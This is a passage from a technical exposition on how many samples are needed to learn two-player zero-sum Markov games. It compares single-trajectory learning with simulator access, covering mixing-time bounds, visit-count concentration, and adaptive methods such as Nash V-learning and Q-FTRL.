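Under uniform play, $\mu_{\min}$ is the rarest state's share divided by AB. Other strategies can make it much smaller, because the two players' probabilities multiply. Suppose the rarest state has a share of 5% and each player has four actions. Uniform play gives $\mu_{\min}=0.05/16=0.003125$. If each player instead uses one of the actions only 1% of the time, the triple with both rare actions has a share of 0.000005, and the run must be 625 times as long to visit that triple as many times as under uniform play. If either player never uses some action, $\mu_{\min}$ is zero.

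The mixing time $t_{\rm mix}$ is the number of steps after which the distribution of the current triple is within total variation distance 1/4 of $\rho$, from any starting triple. It is at most one step longer than the mixing time of the states alone, because the first triple affects later play only through the next state, and from then on the actions depend only on the current state. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2020), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, prove the same one-step increase for the chain of successive pairs of states.

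The two-state game from earlier shows the extra step. When both players toss fair coins, the game spends 3/7 of its time in state 1 in the long run. From either state, the next state's distribution is already within 1/14 of the long-run one, so the states have a mixing time of 1. But a triple such as (1, 1, 1) always leads to state 1, so the next state's distribution is 4/7 away from the long-run one. One more step reduces the distance to 1/14, so the triples have a mixing time of 2.

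### A lower bound on every visit count

A run can stay in one part of the game for a long time, so visits to a triple at consecutive steps are not independent. A standard bound for independent trials therefore applies only to steps that are far enough apart.

The first step of the proof is to find out how far apart they must be. After $t_{\rm mix}$ steps, the distributions from any two starting triples are each within 1/4 of $\rho$, so they are within 1/2 of each other. Every further $t_{\rm mix}$ steps at least halve this distance. Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, states the result as a distance from $\rho$ of at most $2^{-\lfloor n/t_{\rm mix}\rfloor}$ after $n$ steps. (The distances between starting points multiply from one block of steps to the next. The paper's preliminaries have a sum there by mistake.) Let

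$$q=t_{\rm mix}\left\lceil\log_2\frac{2}{\mu_{\min}}\right\rceil .$$

After $q$ steps the distance is at most $\mu_{\min}/2$. Given everything up to step $t$, the chance that a particular triple occurs at step $t+q$ is therefore at least

$$\rho(s,a,b)-\frac{\mu_{\min}}2\;\ge\;\frac{\rho(s,a,b)}2 .$$

Now set aside the first $q$ steps and let T be the number of steps after them, taken as a multiple of $q$. Split these steps into $q$ interleaved subsequences, each containing every $q$-th step. Within one subsequence there are $n=T/q$ chances to hit the triple, and each succeeds with conditional probability at least $p=\rho(s,a,b)/2$ given the earlier ones. The number of hits is then at least as likely to be large as a binomial count with $n$ trials and success probability $p$. Chernoff's bound for such a count gives

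$$\Pr\Big(\text{hits}\le\frac{np}2\Big)\le e^{-np/8}\le e^{-T\mu_{\min}/(16q)} .$$

The subsequences depend on one another, but a union bound does not mind that. If none of them falls short for any triple, each triple has at least $q\cdot np/2=T\rho(s,a,b)/4$ visits. There are $q$ subsequences and SAB triples, so with probability at least 1−δ

$$N(s,a,b)\ge\frac{T\mu_{\min}}4\ \text{ for every triple, provided that}\quad T\ge\frac{16\,q}{\mu_{\min}}\log\frac{q\,SAB}{\delta}.$$

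In the two-state game, $\mu_{\min}=3/28$ and $q=10$. With δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 11,000 steps and guarantees 295 visits to each triple. The rarest triples get about 1,180 visits on average in a run of that length. The guarantee is about a quarter of this average because the proof loses one factor of two by allowing for imperfect mixing and another in Chernoff's bound.

### Paulin's inequality for visit counts

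Analyzing the whole run at once gives a sharper result, which uses a measure of mixing called the pseudo-spectral gap, $g$. For a chain that looks the same forwards and backwards in time, the ordinary spectral gap is the difference between 1 and the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. The triples of a game rarely form such a chain, so Paulin combines $k$ steps of the chain with $k$ steps of its time reversal, divides the spectral gap of the combination by $k$, and defines $g$ as the largest value over all $k$.

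Allowing several steps matters because the one-step gap can be zero even when a chain mixes quickly. Paulin gives the example of a chain of successive pairs of fair coin tosses, where consecutive pairs share one toss. With $k=1$ the gap is zero, although the state after two more tosses is independent of the starting state. With $k=2$ the gap is 1, which gives $g=1/2$.

Paulin proves that $1/g$ is at most $2t_{\rm mix}$, and that a run started from the long-run distribution satisfies a version of Bernstein's inequality in which $g$ multiplies the exponent. Applied to the number of visits to one triple, it bounds the chance of getting less than half the expected number by about $\exp(-gT\rho(s,a,b)/72)$. So each triple has at least $T\mu_{\min}/2$ visits if T is at least about

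$$\frac{72}{g\,\mu_{\min}}\log\frac{SAB}{\delta}\;\le\;\frac{144\,t_{\rm mix}}{\mu_{\min}}\log\frac{SAB}{\delta}.$$

The guaranteed number of visits is twice as large as before, and the factor $\log_2(2/\mu_{\min})$ is gone.

A real run starts from a particular triple, and Paulin gives two ways to account for this. The first discards the first $t_0$ steps and adds $2^{-\lfloor t_0/t_{\rm mix}\rfloor}$ to the failure probability, so discarding ten mixing times adds less than 0.001. The second keeps all the steps but replaces each failure probability by its square root, multiplied by up to $1/\sqrt{\mu_{\min}}$. This more than doubles the logarithm, so discarding is usually better. Earlier versions of the paper, including the one published in 2015, had an incomplete proof of the Bernstein inequalities for general state spaces, which the current version corrects.

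### Accuracy and coverage in the example game

For the game value, the union bound over counts from the previous section requires

$$N(s,a,b)\ge\frac{\gamma^2\log(2SAB\,T/\delta)}{2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

visits to every triple. The run supplies at least $T\mu_{\min}/4$. If δ is divided equally between accuracy and coverage, the sufficient length is

$$T\ge\frac1{\mu_{\min}}\max\left\{\frac{2\gamma^2\log(4SAB\,T/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},\;16\,q\log\frac{2q\,SAB}{\delta}\right\}.$$

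The mixing time appears only in the second term and $\varepsilon$ only in the first, apart from logarithmic factors. Slow mixing therefore sets a minimum length for the run but does not multiply $1/\varepsilon^2$. Observations close together on a trajectory are strongly dependent, which affects when play reaches a triple $(s,a,b)$. But the next state is still a fresh draw from $P(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$, so each visit gives no less information when mixing is slow.

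Take the game with S = 10, A = B = 4, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, and suppose that both players choose uniformly, the rarest state has a long-run share of 5% and $t_{\rm mix}=50$. Then $\mu_{\min}=0.003125$ and $q=500$. Coverage requires 38 million steps. Accuracy of ε = 1 requires about 114,000 visits to each triple, and guaranteeing that many visits requires about 146 million steps. The table shows how the two requirements interact.

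| ε | Steps for accuracy | Required length, t_mix = 50 | Required length, t_mix = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 million | 38 million | 442 million |
| 1 | 146 million | 146 million | 442 million |
| 0.1 | 17.1 billion | 17.1 billion | 17.1 billion |

With simulator access, the same game and ε = 1 took 5.7 million draws. The trajectory's 146 million is 26 times as many, and this ratio has three sources:

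- The logarithm rises from 8.8 to 28.3 because the bound must hold for all possible counts and δ is shared between two requirements. This contributes a factor of 3.2.
- The rarest triple comes up once in 320 steps, whereas a simulator can give each of the 160 triples an equal share. This contributes a factor of 2.
- The proof guarantees only a quarter of the expected visits, which contributes a factor of 4.

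Only the factor of 2 reflects a real disadvantage of the data. The learner can remove most of the logarithmic factor by fixing N in advance and discarding later visits, as described earlier. With N = 38,300, the required length falls to 49 million steps. Using Paulin's inequality for the counts as well reduces it to about 25 million steps. Coverage alone would need 20 million.

Since the first N entries of every triple's list are equivalent to N simulator draws per triple, the same device transfers any theorem for simulator access to a trajectory, including theorems whose proofs need more than Hoeffding's inequality. Absorbing games, for example, require the estimates in other states to be independent of the draws in state $s$. Random counts would break this independence, since the next states drawn in $s$ affect how often play visits the other states. Keeping N visits per triple restores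 it. The learner runs the method on those visits and adds the probability of a shortfall to δ. With the third-power theorems of Zhang and colleagues, the total length is of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\rm mix}}{\mu_{\min}},$$

up to logarithms. For strategies, this requires the smooth solver. With an ordinary exact solver, the row-based bound gives a 1-Nash pair in the example game from 254,000 visits per triple, or 325 million steps with the elementary bound on counts.

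### The same two terms in other problems

Wolfer and Kontorovich find this division when estimating an ordinary Markov chain with $d$ states from one trajectory. They want every row of the transition matrix to have a total absolute error below ε. Let $\pi_\star$ be the long-run share of the rarest state. Up to logarithmic factors, a sufficient length is

$$\frac{d}{\pi_\star\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{g\,\pi_\star}.$$

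They also prove lower bounds of order $d/(\pi_\star\varepsilon^2)$ and $d\log d/g$ for any estimation method. When all states have the same share, these match the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. So a better proof could not remove the minimum length that slow mixing imposes on learning from one trajectory.

Two constructions produce the lower bounds. In one, every state leads to one rare state with the same small probability, and only the rare state's row is unknown. The chain mixes within two steps, but the learner must wait for each visit to the rare state. In the other, a third of the states form an inner group, and each inner state has two outer states attached to it. At each step spent in the inner group, play moves to a different inner state only with a small probability η, and $g$ is between η/4 and η. The learner cannot estimate the transitions around an inner state before play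 gets there, and reaching all the inner states takes on the order of $(d/\eta)\log d$ steps. The learner needs this many steps even if it will accept a fairly large error.

Estimating the game's own transition rows needs order $S/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ steps, because each triple leads to only S possible next states and the players' strategies determine the rest of the next triple. Applying the theorem directly to the game, with the triples treated as SAB unrelated states, would replace $d$ with SAB and give a step count larger by a factor of AB.

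For a single decision maker, Chen and colleagues give a comparable result for Q-learning on a trajectory. Their Theorem 4.12 assumes a fixed strategy that generates the data, γ of at least 1/2 and ε of at most 1. Q-learning then estimates every entry of the optimal Q function to within ε after

$$T\ge\frac{c\log^2(SAT/\delta)}{\mu_{\min}}\max\left\{\frac{\log^3T}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},\;\frac{t_{\rm mix}}{1-\gamma}\right\}$$

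steps, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The proof compares the trajectory with simulator access. In a window of about $t_{\rm mix}/\mu_{\min}$ steps, up to logarithms, each state and action occurs at least about $t_{\rm mix}$ times, so the window does at least as much as $t_{\rm mix}$ rounds in which a simulator updates every entry.

The second term contains an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the plug-in method. Q-learning changes an estimate by only a small fraction η at each visit, so removing the initial error takes about $1/(\eta(1-\gamma))$ visits. The analysis in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) requires η to be at most of order $1/t_{\rm mix}$, which leads to this term. The plug-in method, by contrast, can apply Shapley's operator as many times as necessary without collecting more data.

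Older bounds for Q-learning multiplied $1/\varepsilon^2$ by the mixing time. For example, Qu and Wierman proved a bound of order $t_{\rm mix}/(\mu_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$. In the same year, Li and colleagues proved a bound whose accuracy term is smaller by a factor of $t_{\rm mix}/\mu_{\min}$, which would be 16,000 for the occupancy and mixing time in the example. That term still had the fifth power of the effective horizon. Later work reduced this to the fourth power (Theorem 4.12), and Chen and colleagues note that a lower bound for the algorithm matches it. Li and colleagues prove that a variant of Q-learning that reduces the variance of its updates achieves the third power.

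### Strategies that depend on the past

If the players' choices depend on earlier play, the triples need not form a Markov chain, and there may be no long-run distribution from which to define $\mu_{\min}$. Banerjee and colleagues instead assume that, after any history, the expected time until play returns to any given triple is below some number R. For fixed strategies, R corresponds to $1/\mu_{\min}$. R is always at least SAB/2, because each step visits only one triple.

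They call the requirement that no triple occur too rarely or too often a "Goldilocks principle". A triple that occurs too often leaves too few steps for the others. A bound on return times controls only the average number of visits, so they also need a mixing condition to keep the actual number close to that average.

That condition limits how much the current triple can affect the probabilities of everything from a later step onward. The weaker version requires these effects to sum to at most a constant C over all later steps, and the stronger version requires them to shrink geometrically. A strategy that looks back only $j$ steps adds at most $j-1$ to C.

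For a problem with $d$ states and $k$ controls, Banerjee and colleagues summarise the results as $d^2k$ samples under strong mixing and $d^2k^2$ under weak mixing. In a game, $k$ is AB, so weak mixing multiplies the number of samples by AB. This extra factor comes entirely from the visit counts. Under weak mixing, the proof uses a Hoeffding-type inequality, which bounds the count as if every step could change it. The count may then vary by about $C\sqrt T$, which is small compared with the expected T/R visits only if T is larger than order $C^2R^2$. Under strong mixing, the proof uses a Bernstein-type inequality, which accounts for a rare triple being absent at most steps, and order R is enough if C is a constant and no triple is ever much more likely than 1/R.

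In the example game, where R is 320 and C can be as large as 100, the Hoeffding-type bound would need about 310 billion steps to guarantee a quarter of the expected visits, compared with 38 million in the argument for fixed strategies. The accuracy part is the same under both conditions, and for whole transition rows it is of order $S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ if R is of order SAB. Ignoring C and logarithms, weak mixing therefore matters only when $\varepsilon^2$ is larger than about $1/(AB)$.

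A game can mix well under each fixed pair of actions but poorly when the players switch between pairs. Banerjee and colleagues give three transition matrices on three states. Each is aperiodic and allows play to reach every state from every other. But the first always moves play from state 1 to state 2, the second from 2 to 3, and the third from 3 to 1. If two players rotate through three pairs of actions with these transitions, play eventually enters the cycle 1, 2, 3 and never leaves it. Each state then occurs with only one of the three pairs, so six of the nine combinations of state and action pair never occur again.

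Switching controls on a fixed schedule can also reduce the data needed. Suppose that one control almost never leads to a certain state, another almost never leads to a different state, and all other transitions are reasonably likely. Alternating the two controls makes both states easy to reach. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, alternating can take less than half the data needed to learn each control's transitions in a separate run. They find the same effect in a simulated warehouse whose manager alternates between a low and a high price.

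When the strategies change during learning, the argument with interleaved steps still works if, whatever the history, every triple has at least some fixed positive chance of occurring a set number of steps later. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, prove that this condition holds for a single decision maker whose strategy always stays close enough to one that mixes.

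### Periodic games

A game that visits its states in a fixed cycle never mixes, even if its trajectory covers the triples well. Suppose play cycles through ten states in a fixed order and both players choose uniformly among four actions. The starting state determines the state at every later step, so the state's distribution never approaches the long-run average and $t_{\rm mix}$ is infinite. Each triple still comes up once every 160 steps on average.

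Here the cover time is more useful. Chen and colleagues define it as a length $t_{\rm cover}$ such that any window longer than this contains every triple with probability at least 1/2. If the same holds for windows of exactly $t_{\rm cover}$ steps, whatever happened before, Chernoff's bound for the number of successful windows shows that

$$N(s,a,b)\ge\frac{T}{4\,t_{\rm cover}}\ \text{ for every triple, provided that}\quad T\ge16\,t_{\rm cover}\log\frac1\delta,$$

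with probability at least 1−δ. There is no union over triples, because a successful window contains all of them.

In the ten-state cycle, 900 steps are enough for a window. Play visits each state 90 times, and the chance of missing at least one of the 160 triples is at most $160\,(15/16)^{90}$, or about 0.48. The bound guarantees one visit to each triple per 3,600 steps, far fewer than the actual average, because it counts only one visit per successful window even if a triple occurs several times. The cover time also multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$, both here and in the corresponding bound of Li and colleagues for Q-learning, so the mixing-time bound is preferable whenever the chain mixes reasonably fast.

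### States behind a long sequence of actions

A moderate run can be too short even when the mixing time is short. For example, a game might have ten states in a row and four actions for each player. In each of the first nine states, one of the 16 pairs of actions leads to the next state, and the other 15 send play back to the first. From the tenth state, play always returns to the first.

Under uniform play, each state is visited one-sixteenth as often as the one before it. The tenth has a long-run share of about $1.4\times10^{-11}$, so $\mu_{\min}$ is below $10^{-12}$, and visiting a given one of its triples takes more than a trillion steps on average. But the mixing time of the triples is only 2, because play almost always goes straight back to the first state. The trajectory therefore approaches its long-run distribution quickly but rarely visits most of the triples the learner needs to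 sample.

The tenth state can still matter for the game value, because players at equilibrium reach it in nine steps if their equilibrium strategies choose the right pair of actions in each state. A simulator could sample it as easily as any other state. To reach it reliably on a trajectory, the players would have to adapt their strategies to what they have already learned.

Banerjee and colleagues' inventory example has a bound of the same kind. Stock falls gradually until the manager reorders, and their bound on the return time grows exponentially with the difference between the reorder-up-to level and twice the reorder level. It is therefore worth computing or estimating $\mu_{\min}$ for a particular game before using any formula that contains it. Treating $1/\mu_{\min}$ as roughly SAB assumes that all triples are about equally common.

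### When the mixing time is unknown

A learner who does not know the transition probabilities usually does not know the mixing time either. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, show how to estimate both the rarest state's share $\pi_\star$ and the pseudo-spectral gap $g$ from one trajectory. For a relative error of η, the sufficient lengths are of order

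$$\frac1{g\,\pi_\star\eta^2}\ \text{ for }\pi_\star\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1{g^3\pi_\star\eta^2}\ \text{ for }g,$$

up to logarithms. The first is the best possible up to logarithms, but for the second they prove only a lower bound of order $d/(g\eta^2)$. They also construct confidence intervals for both quantities from the trajectory alone, so the user does not have to know either in advance.

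If the players' strategies are known, this method is better applied to the states than to the triples, because the two mixing times differ by at most one step and the shares of the triples can be computed from those of the states. In the example game, $g$ is at least 1/100. The upper bound on the number of steps needed to estimate $g$ to within half its value is of order 80 million for the chain of states and 1.3 billion for the chain of triples. Even the smaller figure, which leaves out constants and logarithms, exceeds the 38 million steps that coverage requires when the mixing time is known.

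Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier (2026), in *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains*, extend the estimate to continuous state spaces and use it in Paulin's inequality to obtain confidence intervals. They note that these intervals are no longer strictly valid for every finite sample size.

A learner who can choose when to stop needs none of these estimates. The learner can count visits during play and continue until every triple has N visits to keep, so no part of δ has to cover the chance of a shortfall. In the example game with ε = 1, the rarest triples reach the simulator's N = 35,500 after about 11.4 million steps on average, twice the simulator's total. The actual run will usually be somewhat longer because it ends only when the last triple reaches N. The mixing time is needed only to predict the run's length beforehand or to guarantee that a run of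 fixed length will be enough.

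## How the sample size grows with the number of actions

With the plug-in method, the number of samples grows at least in proportion to AB, the number of action pairs in each state. With a simulator, the method has to sample every pair. On a trajectory, the rarest triple of a state and two actions occurs at most once every SAB steps on average. If each player has 1,000 actions, AB is a million. Methods that adapt their sampling to the game don't estimate each triple separately, so they can need a number of samples proportional to only A+B, which is 2,000 in this example.

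### One state with noisy payoffs

A game with a single state shows where the saving comes from. Let $M$ be an A-by-B matrix of expected payoffs between 0 and 1, and suppose the players see a noisy payoff in the same range each time they choose a pair of actions. If every estimated entry is within ε/2 of the true one, the amounts the two players could gain by deviating from the estimated equilibrium sum to at most ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, $2\log(2AB/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ observations per entry are enough to reach this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 actions per player, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,500 observations for each of a million entries, or 3.5 billion in total.

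Checking a given pair of mixed strategies $(x,y)$ is much cheaper. The sum of the possible gains is

$$\max_a M(a,y)-\min_b M(x,b),$$

where $M(a,y)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ against the mix $y$. Only A+B such averages appear. To estimate $M(a,y)$, we can draw the second player's action from $y$ each time and average the payoffs. Since every payoff lies between 0 and 1, this takes no more observations with 1,000 columns than with two. In the example, about 2,260 observations for each of the 2,000 averages give the sum to within 0.1, for a total of 4.5 million. The pair must be fixed before these observations.

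### Finding the pair with two no-regret learners

To find a good pair at a similar cost, let each player run a no-regret algorithm. The regret of such an algorithm is the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual play and what the player earned. Over T rounds with actions $a_t$ and $b_t$, the two regrets are

$$R_1=\max_a\sum_t M(a,b_t)-\sum_t M(a_t,b_t),\qquad R_2=\sum_t M(a_t,b_t)-\min_b\sum_t M(a_t,b).$$

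When we add them, the payoffs that the players actually earned cancel. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the fractions of rounds in which each player chose each action, then

$$\max_a M(a,\bar y)-\min_b M(\bar x,b)=\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}.$$

So the average strategies are close to equilibrium whenever both regrets are small compared with T.

A player can keep the regret small without knowing the matrix. After choosing action $a$, which had probability $x_t(a)$, and receiving payoff $r$, the player estimates the loss of $a$ as $(1-r)/x_t(a)$ and the loss of every other action as 0. If an action has probability 0.1 and pays 0.7, its estimated loss is 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.3. The player adds up these estimates and makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp(-\eta\cdot\text{total loss})$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Standard versions of this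 method have regret of order $\sqrt{AT\log A}$ whatever the opponent does, with no dependence on $B$. If each player has $k$ actions, $k\log k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are therefore enough, up to a constant.

The saving is also possible without noise. When each query reveals an entry exactly, order $k\log k/\varepsilon^2$ queries are enough to find an ε-Nash pair, according to a 2016 result by Fearnley and Savani that Zhang and colleagues cite. The same work has a lower bound of order $k^2$ for ε at most $1/k$. Reading the whole matrix takes $k^2$ exact queries, which is fewer once ε is below about $\sqrt{\log k/k}$, or 0.08 for 1,000 actions if we ignore constants. With noisy payoffs, reading the whole matrix also takes a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ more queries, so the no-regret approach keeps its advantage at every accuracy.

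### Lower bounds with and without known payoffs

Zhang and colleagues prove two lower bounds for discounted games with simulator access. Both apply to learning the game value and to learning strategies, for small enough ε and δ. If the learner knows the payoffs or can observe them while sampling, the number of draws must be at least of order

$$\frac{S(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

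up to logarithmic factors in S, A and B. If the learner receives the payoffs only after sampling, AB replaces A+B.

The $A+B$ lower bound follows from the lower bound for a single decision maker. If the player with fewer actions has no influence on payoffs or transitions, the other player faces a single-player decision problem with $\max(A,B)$ actions, and $\max(A,B) \ge (A+B)/2$.

It is hard to get AB in this way, because changing one entry of a matrix often leaves its value unchanged. Suppose every entry is 1/2. Raising one entry to 0.6 leaves the value at 1/2, since the second player avoids that column, and so does lowering one entry, since the first player avoids that row. The value rises only if at least one entry in every column is raised. Raising the value to 0.6 with such changes requires raising a whole row, and there are only A rows to choose from.

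Payoffs that arrive later can make any single entry decisive. A simplified version of Zhang and colleagues' hard games, in which each pair of actions has its own copy of a paying state, shows the idea with three actions each. Let the usual value of a copy be 1, and let the copy for the pair (2, 2) have an unknown value $v$ slightly below 1. Compare two possible payoff functions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&v&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\1&v&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

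The left matrix has value 1 whatever $v$ is, because the first player can use another row. In the right matrix, the other payoffs in column 2 are 0, and $v$ is the highest entry in its column and the lowest in its row, so it is the value of the game. A learner who knew this in advance would sample only the pair (2, 2). If the learner sees the payoffs only after sampling, any of the AB pairs could turn out to determine the value, so the learner must have sampled every pair enough to estimate it accurately.

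This simplified version gives a bound only for learning values, since action 2 is optimal for both players on the right whatever $v$ is. In the full proof, the later payoffs lower the rest of the column only slightly, so a small change in one triple's transitions also determines which actions the players should choose. The bound therefore applies to learning strategies too.

With a single decision maker, the gap disappears because both lower bounds are of order A. The matrix has one column, and its value is its largest entry. Raising any one entry far enough changes the best action, and no opponent can respond by avoiding that entry. The learner must therefore test all A actions even when the payoffs are known.

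The plug-in method is also optimal for known payoffs if one of the players has few actions. Zhang and colleagues say the condition is that one player has far more actions than the other, which is not quite right. The ratio of AB to A+B is always between half the smaller number of actions and the smaller number itself. With a million actions against 1,000, the plug-in method still uses 999 times as many samples as the A+B rate.

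### Nash V-learning

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) shows that keeping regret low against an arbitrary opponent in a Markov game with many states is computationally as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers rely on being hard. Running a general no-regret algorithm for each player over the whole game is therefore unlikely to be efficient. The paper's Nash V-learning method instead runs a small no-regret algorithm in each state at each step of an episode, for both players.

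For each state $s$ and step $h$, the first player stores an optimistic value estimate $V_h(s)$, a loss $L_h(s,a)$ for each of its own actions $a$, its current mix $\mu_h(\cdot\mid s)$ and the number of visits. On the $t$-th visit to $s$ at step $h$, the player does the following.

1. Draw an action $a$ from the current mix, and observe the payoff $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Move the value estimate towards $r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t$ with weight $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$, and cap it at H. The bonus $\beta_t$, of order $\sqrt{H^4A/t}$ up to logarithms, keeps the estimate above the true value with high probability.
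3. Estimate the loss of action $a$ as $(H-r-V_{h+1}(s'))/(\mu_h(a\mid s)+\eta_t)$ and that of every other action as 0. The small number $\eta_t$ prevents very large estimates.
4. Average this into $L_h(s,\cdot)$ with the same weight $\alpha_t$, and make the new mix proportional to $\exp(-(\eta_t/\alpha_t)L_h(s,\cdot))$.

The second player keeps a pessimistic estimate and updates its actions in the same way. The weights favour recent visits because early visits used poor estimates of later values. With H = 10, the most recent tenth of visits gets about two thirds of the total weight.

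Neither player keeps count of the opponent's actions. A change in the opponent's mixed strategy changes the distribution of both the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, but the no-regret algorithm already allows the losses to change from visit to visit. The bonus therefore depends on the number of visits to the state, $N_h(s)$, not on $N_h(s, a, b)$. With 10 states, 10 steps and 1,000 actions per player, each player keeps 100,000 loss estimates, whereas a table covering every combination of state, step and both players' actions would have 100 million entries.

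The resulting strategies are awkward to use because they depend on earlier states and random choices, and the player has to store the mixes from all K episodes. To play one, the player first picks a past episode at random. At each step, the player counts the visits to the current state at that step before the chosen episode, picks one of those visits with probabilities derived from the weights $\alpha_t$, and plays the mix used on that visit. The episode of that visit then replaces the chosen episode for the next step.

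Bai and colleagues prove that V-learning needs at most order $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $H^7S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, up to logarithmic factors, to find strategies for which the amounts each player could gain by changing strategy alone, from a fixed starting state, sum to at most ε. Their other algorithm, Nash Q-learning, keeps an estimate for every combination of a state and the two players' actions, and its bound is $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. V-learning has the better bound when AB/(A+B) exceeds H. If both players have the same number of actions, this happens when each has more than 2H.

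### Q-FTRL

With a simulator, the learner can reduce the dependence on H and get simpler strategies. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) presents Q-FTRL, a method that works backward from the last step of the game, finishing each step before starting the previous one. Q-FTRL combines Q-learning with "follow the regularized leader", the family of no-regret algorithms that includes exponential weights.

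At step $h$ the method goes through K rounds. In each round, the first player's part of the method works as follows.

1. For every state $s$ and every own action $a$, draw the opponent's action $b$ from the opponent's current mix in $s$. Then ask the simulator for one next state $s'$ from the triple $(s,a,b)$.
2. Compute $q(s,a)=r+\hat V_{h+1}(s')$, where $\hat V_{h+1}$ is the finished estimate for the next step.
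3. Average $q(s,a)$ into the running estimate $Q(s,a)$.
4. Make the new mix in each state proportional to $\exp(\eta Q(s,\cdot))$.

The second player does the same with its own draws. At the end of the K rounds, each player's strategy at step $h$ is a weighted average of its K mixes, with weights fixed in advance. This strategy depends only on the state and the step, so the players don't need to replay past episodes. Each player stores estimates only for its own actions and doesn't need to see which action the opponent's mix produced.

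Each round uses $S(A+B)$ draws per step, for a total of $KHS(A+B)$. In a game with 10 states and four actions per player, that is 80 draws per step in each round. The number of draws from a particular triple is random because the opponent's action is random, but no estimate depends on this number, since each $Q(s,a)$ averages exactly $K$ draws. The opponent's mix changes with the results of earlier rounds, so these draws do not all have the same distribution, and the proof therefore uses Freedman's inequality.

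The theorem requires K to be of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, so the total is $H^4S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ simulator draws. The theorem holds for every ε up to H, and a lower bound of order $H^4S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ matches this total. The improvement in H comes partly from a regret bound whose main term depends on the variance of the losses instead of their largest square. For V-learning, Li and colleagues report a rate of $H^5S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, which is better than the rate in the original theorem. They cite both the original paper and a later analysis by Jin and colleagues.

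### Choosing between the plug-in method and the adaptive methods

The table compares the rates, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a game with 10 states, H = 10 and ε = 1. The V-learning figures use the original theorem, and the later rate would make them ten times smaller.

| Actions per player | AB | A+B | Plug-in, simulator draws | Q-FTRL, simulator draws | V-learning, transitions in play |
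|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million | 800 million |
| 50 | 2,500 | 100 | 250 million | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 100 billion | 200 million | 200 billion |

When each player has four actions, adaptive sampling reduces the number of samples by at most a factor of two. With 50 actions each, it reduces the number by a factor of 25, and with 1,000 by a factor of 500. V-learning seems to need many samples here because its sample size grows with a higher power of H, but it doesn't need a simulator.

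The omitted logarithms can reverse the comparison. The theorem for Q-FTRL contains the fourth power of $\log(KS(A+B)/\delta)$. With 1,000 actions per player and δ = 0.05, this factor is about 1.3 million, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The corresponding factor in a plug-in bound with a single logarithm is about 21. If the two bounds had equal constants, Q-FTRL's would be smaller only when each player had well over 100,000 actions. The method may need far fewer draws in practice, but this theorem is a poor basis for choosing how many to use.

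With the cut-off described earlier, Q-FTRL also works for discounted games. Its sample size grows with A+B instead of AB, but with the fourth power of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, instead of the third. Ignoring logarithms, this gives a smaller sample size when AB/(A+B) is larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$. If each player has 50 actions, AB/(A+B) is 25, so the condition holds at γ = 0.9, where the effective horizon is 10, but not at γ = 0.99, where it is 100.

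The plug-in method's main advantage is that, as Chen and colleagues point out, a learned model can often be used to solve new tasks without further interaction. The adaptive methods draw the opponent's actions from mixes that suit one payoff function, so new payoffs generally require new samples. To solve m games that differ only in their payoffs, Q-FTRL needs on the order of m(A+B) draws, while the plug-in method needs on the order of AB, ignoring a factor of log m. These are equal at m = 2 when each player has four actions, at m = 25 when each has 50, and at m = 500 when each has 1,000. A designer who keeps adjusting the payoffs can quickly reach that many games.

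### Results from 2026 on matrix games

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies noisy matrix games and requires the strategies used at round $t$, not just the average strategies, to be close to equilibrium. According to the paper, players who see only their own payoffs can achieve a gap (the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategy) of order $t^{-1/4}$ at best with high probability, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ for average strategies. The paper studies players who also see each other's actions and can therefore estimate the matrix.

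Its simplest method runs in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, the players estimate every entry from the previous epoch's data and solve the estimated game. Each player then follows its equilibrium mix with probability 1−α and explores by picking an action uniformly with probability α. Some entries may appear only when both players explore, which happens with probability α². If each player has $k$ actions, the error in such an entry is of order $k/(\alpha\sqrt t)$, while exploring adds order α to the gap. The best choice is $\alpha\approx\sqrt k\,t^{-1/4}$, which gives a gap of the same order. This α is below 1 only after about $k^2$ rounds, so until then the players should explore in every round.

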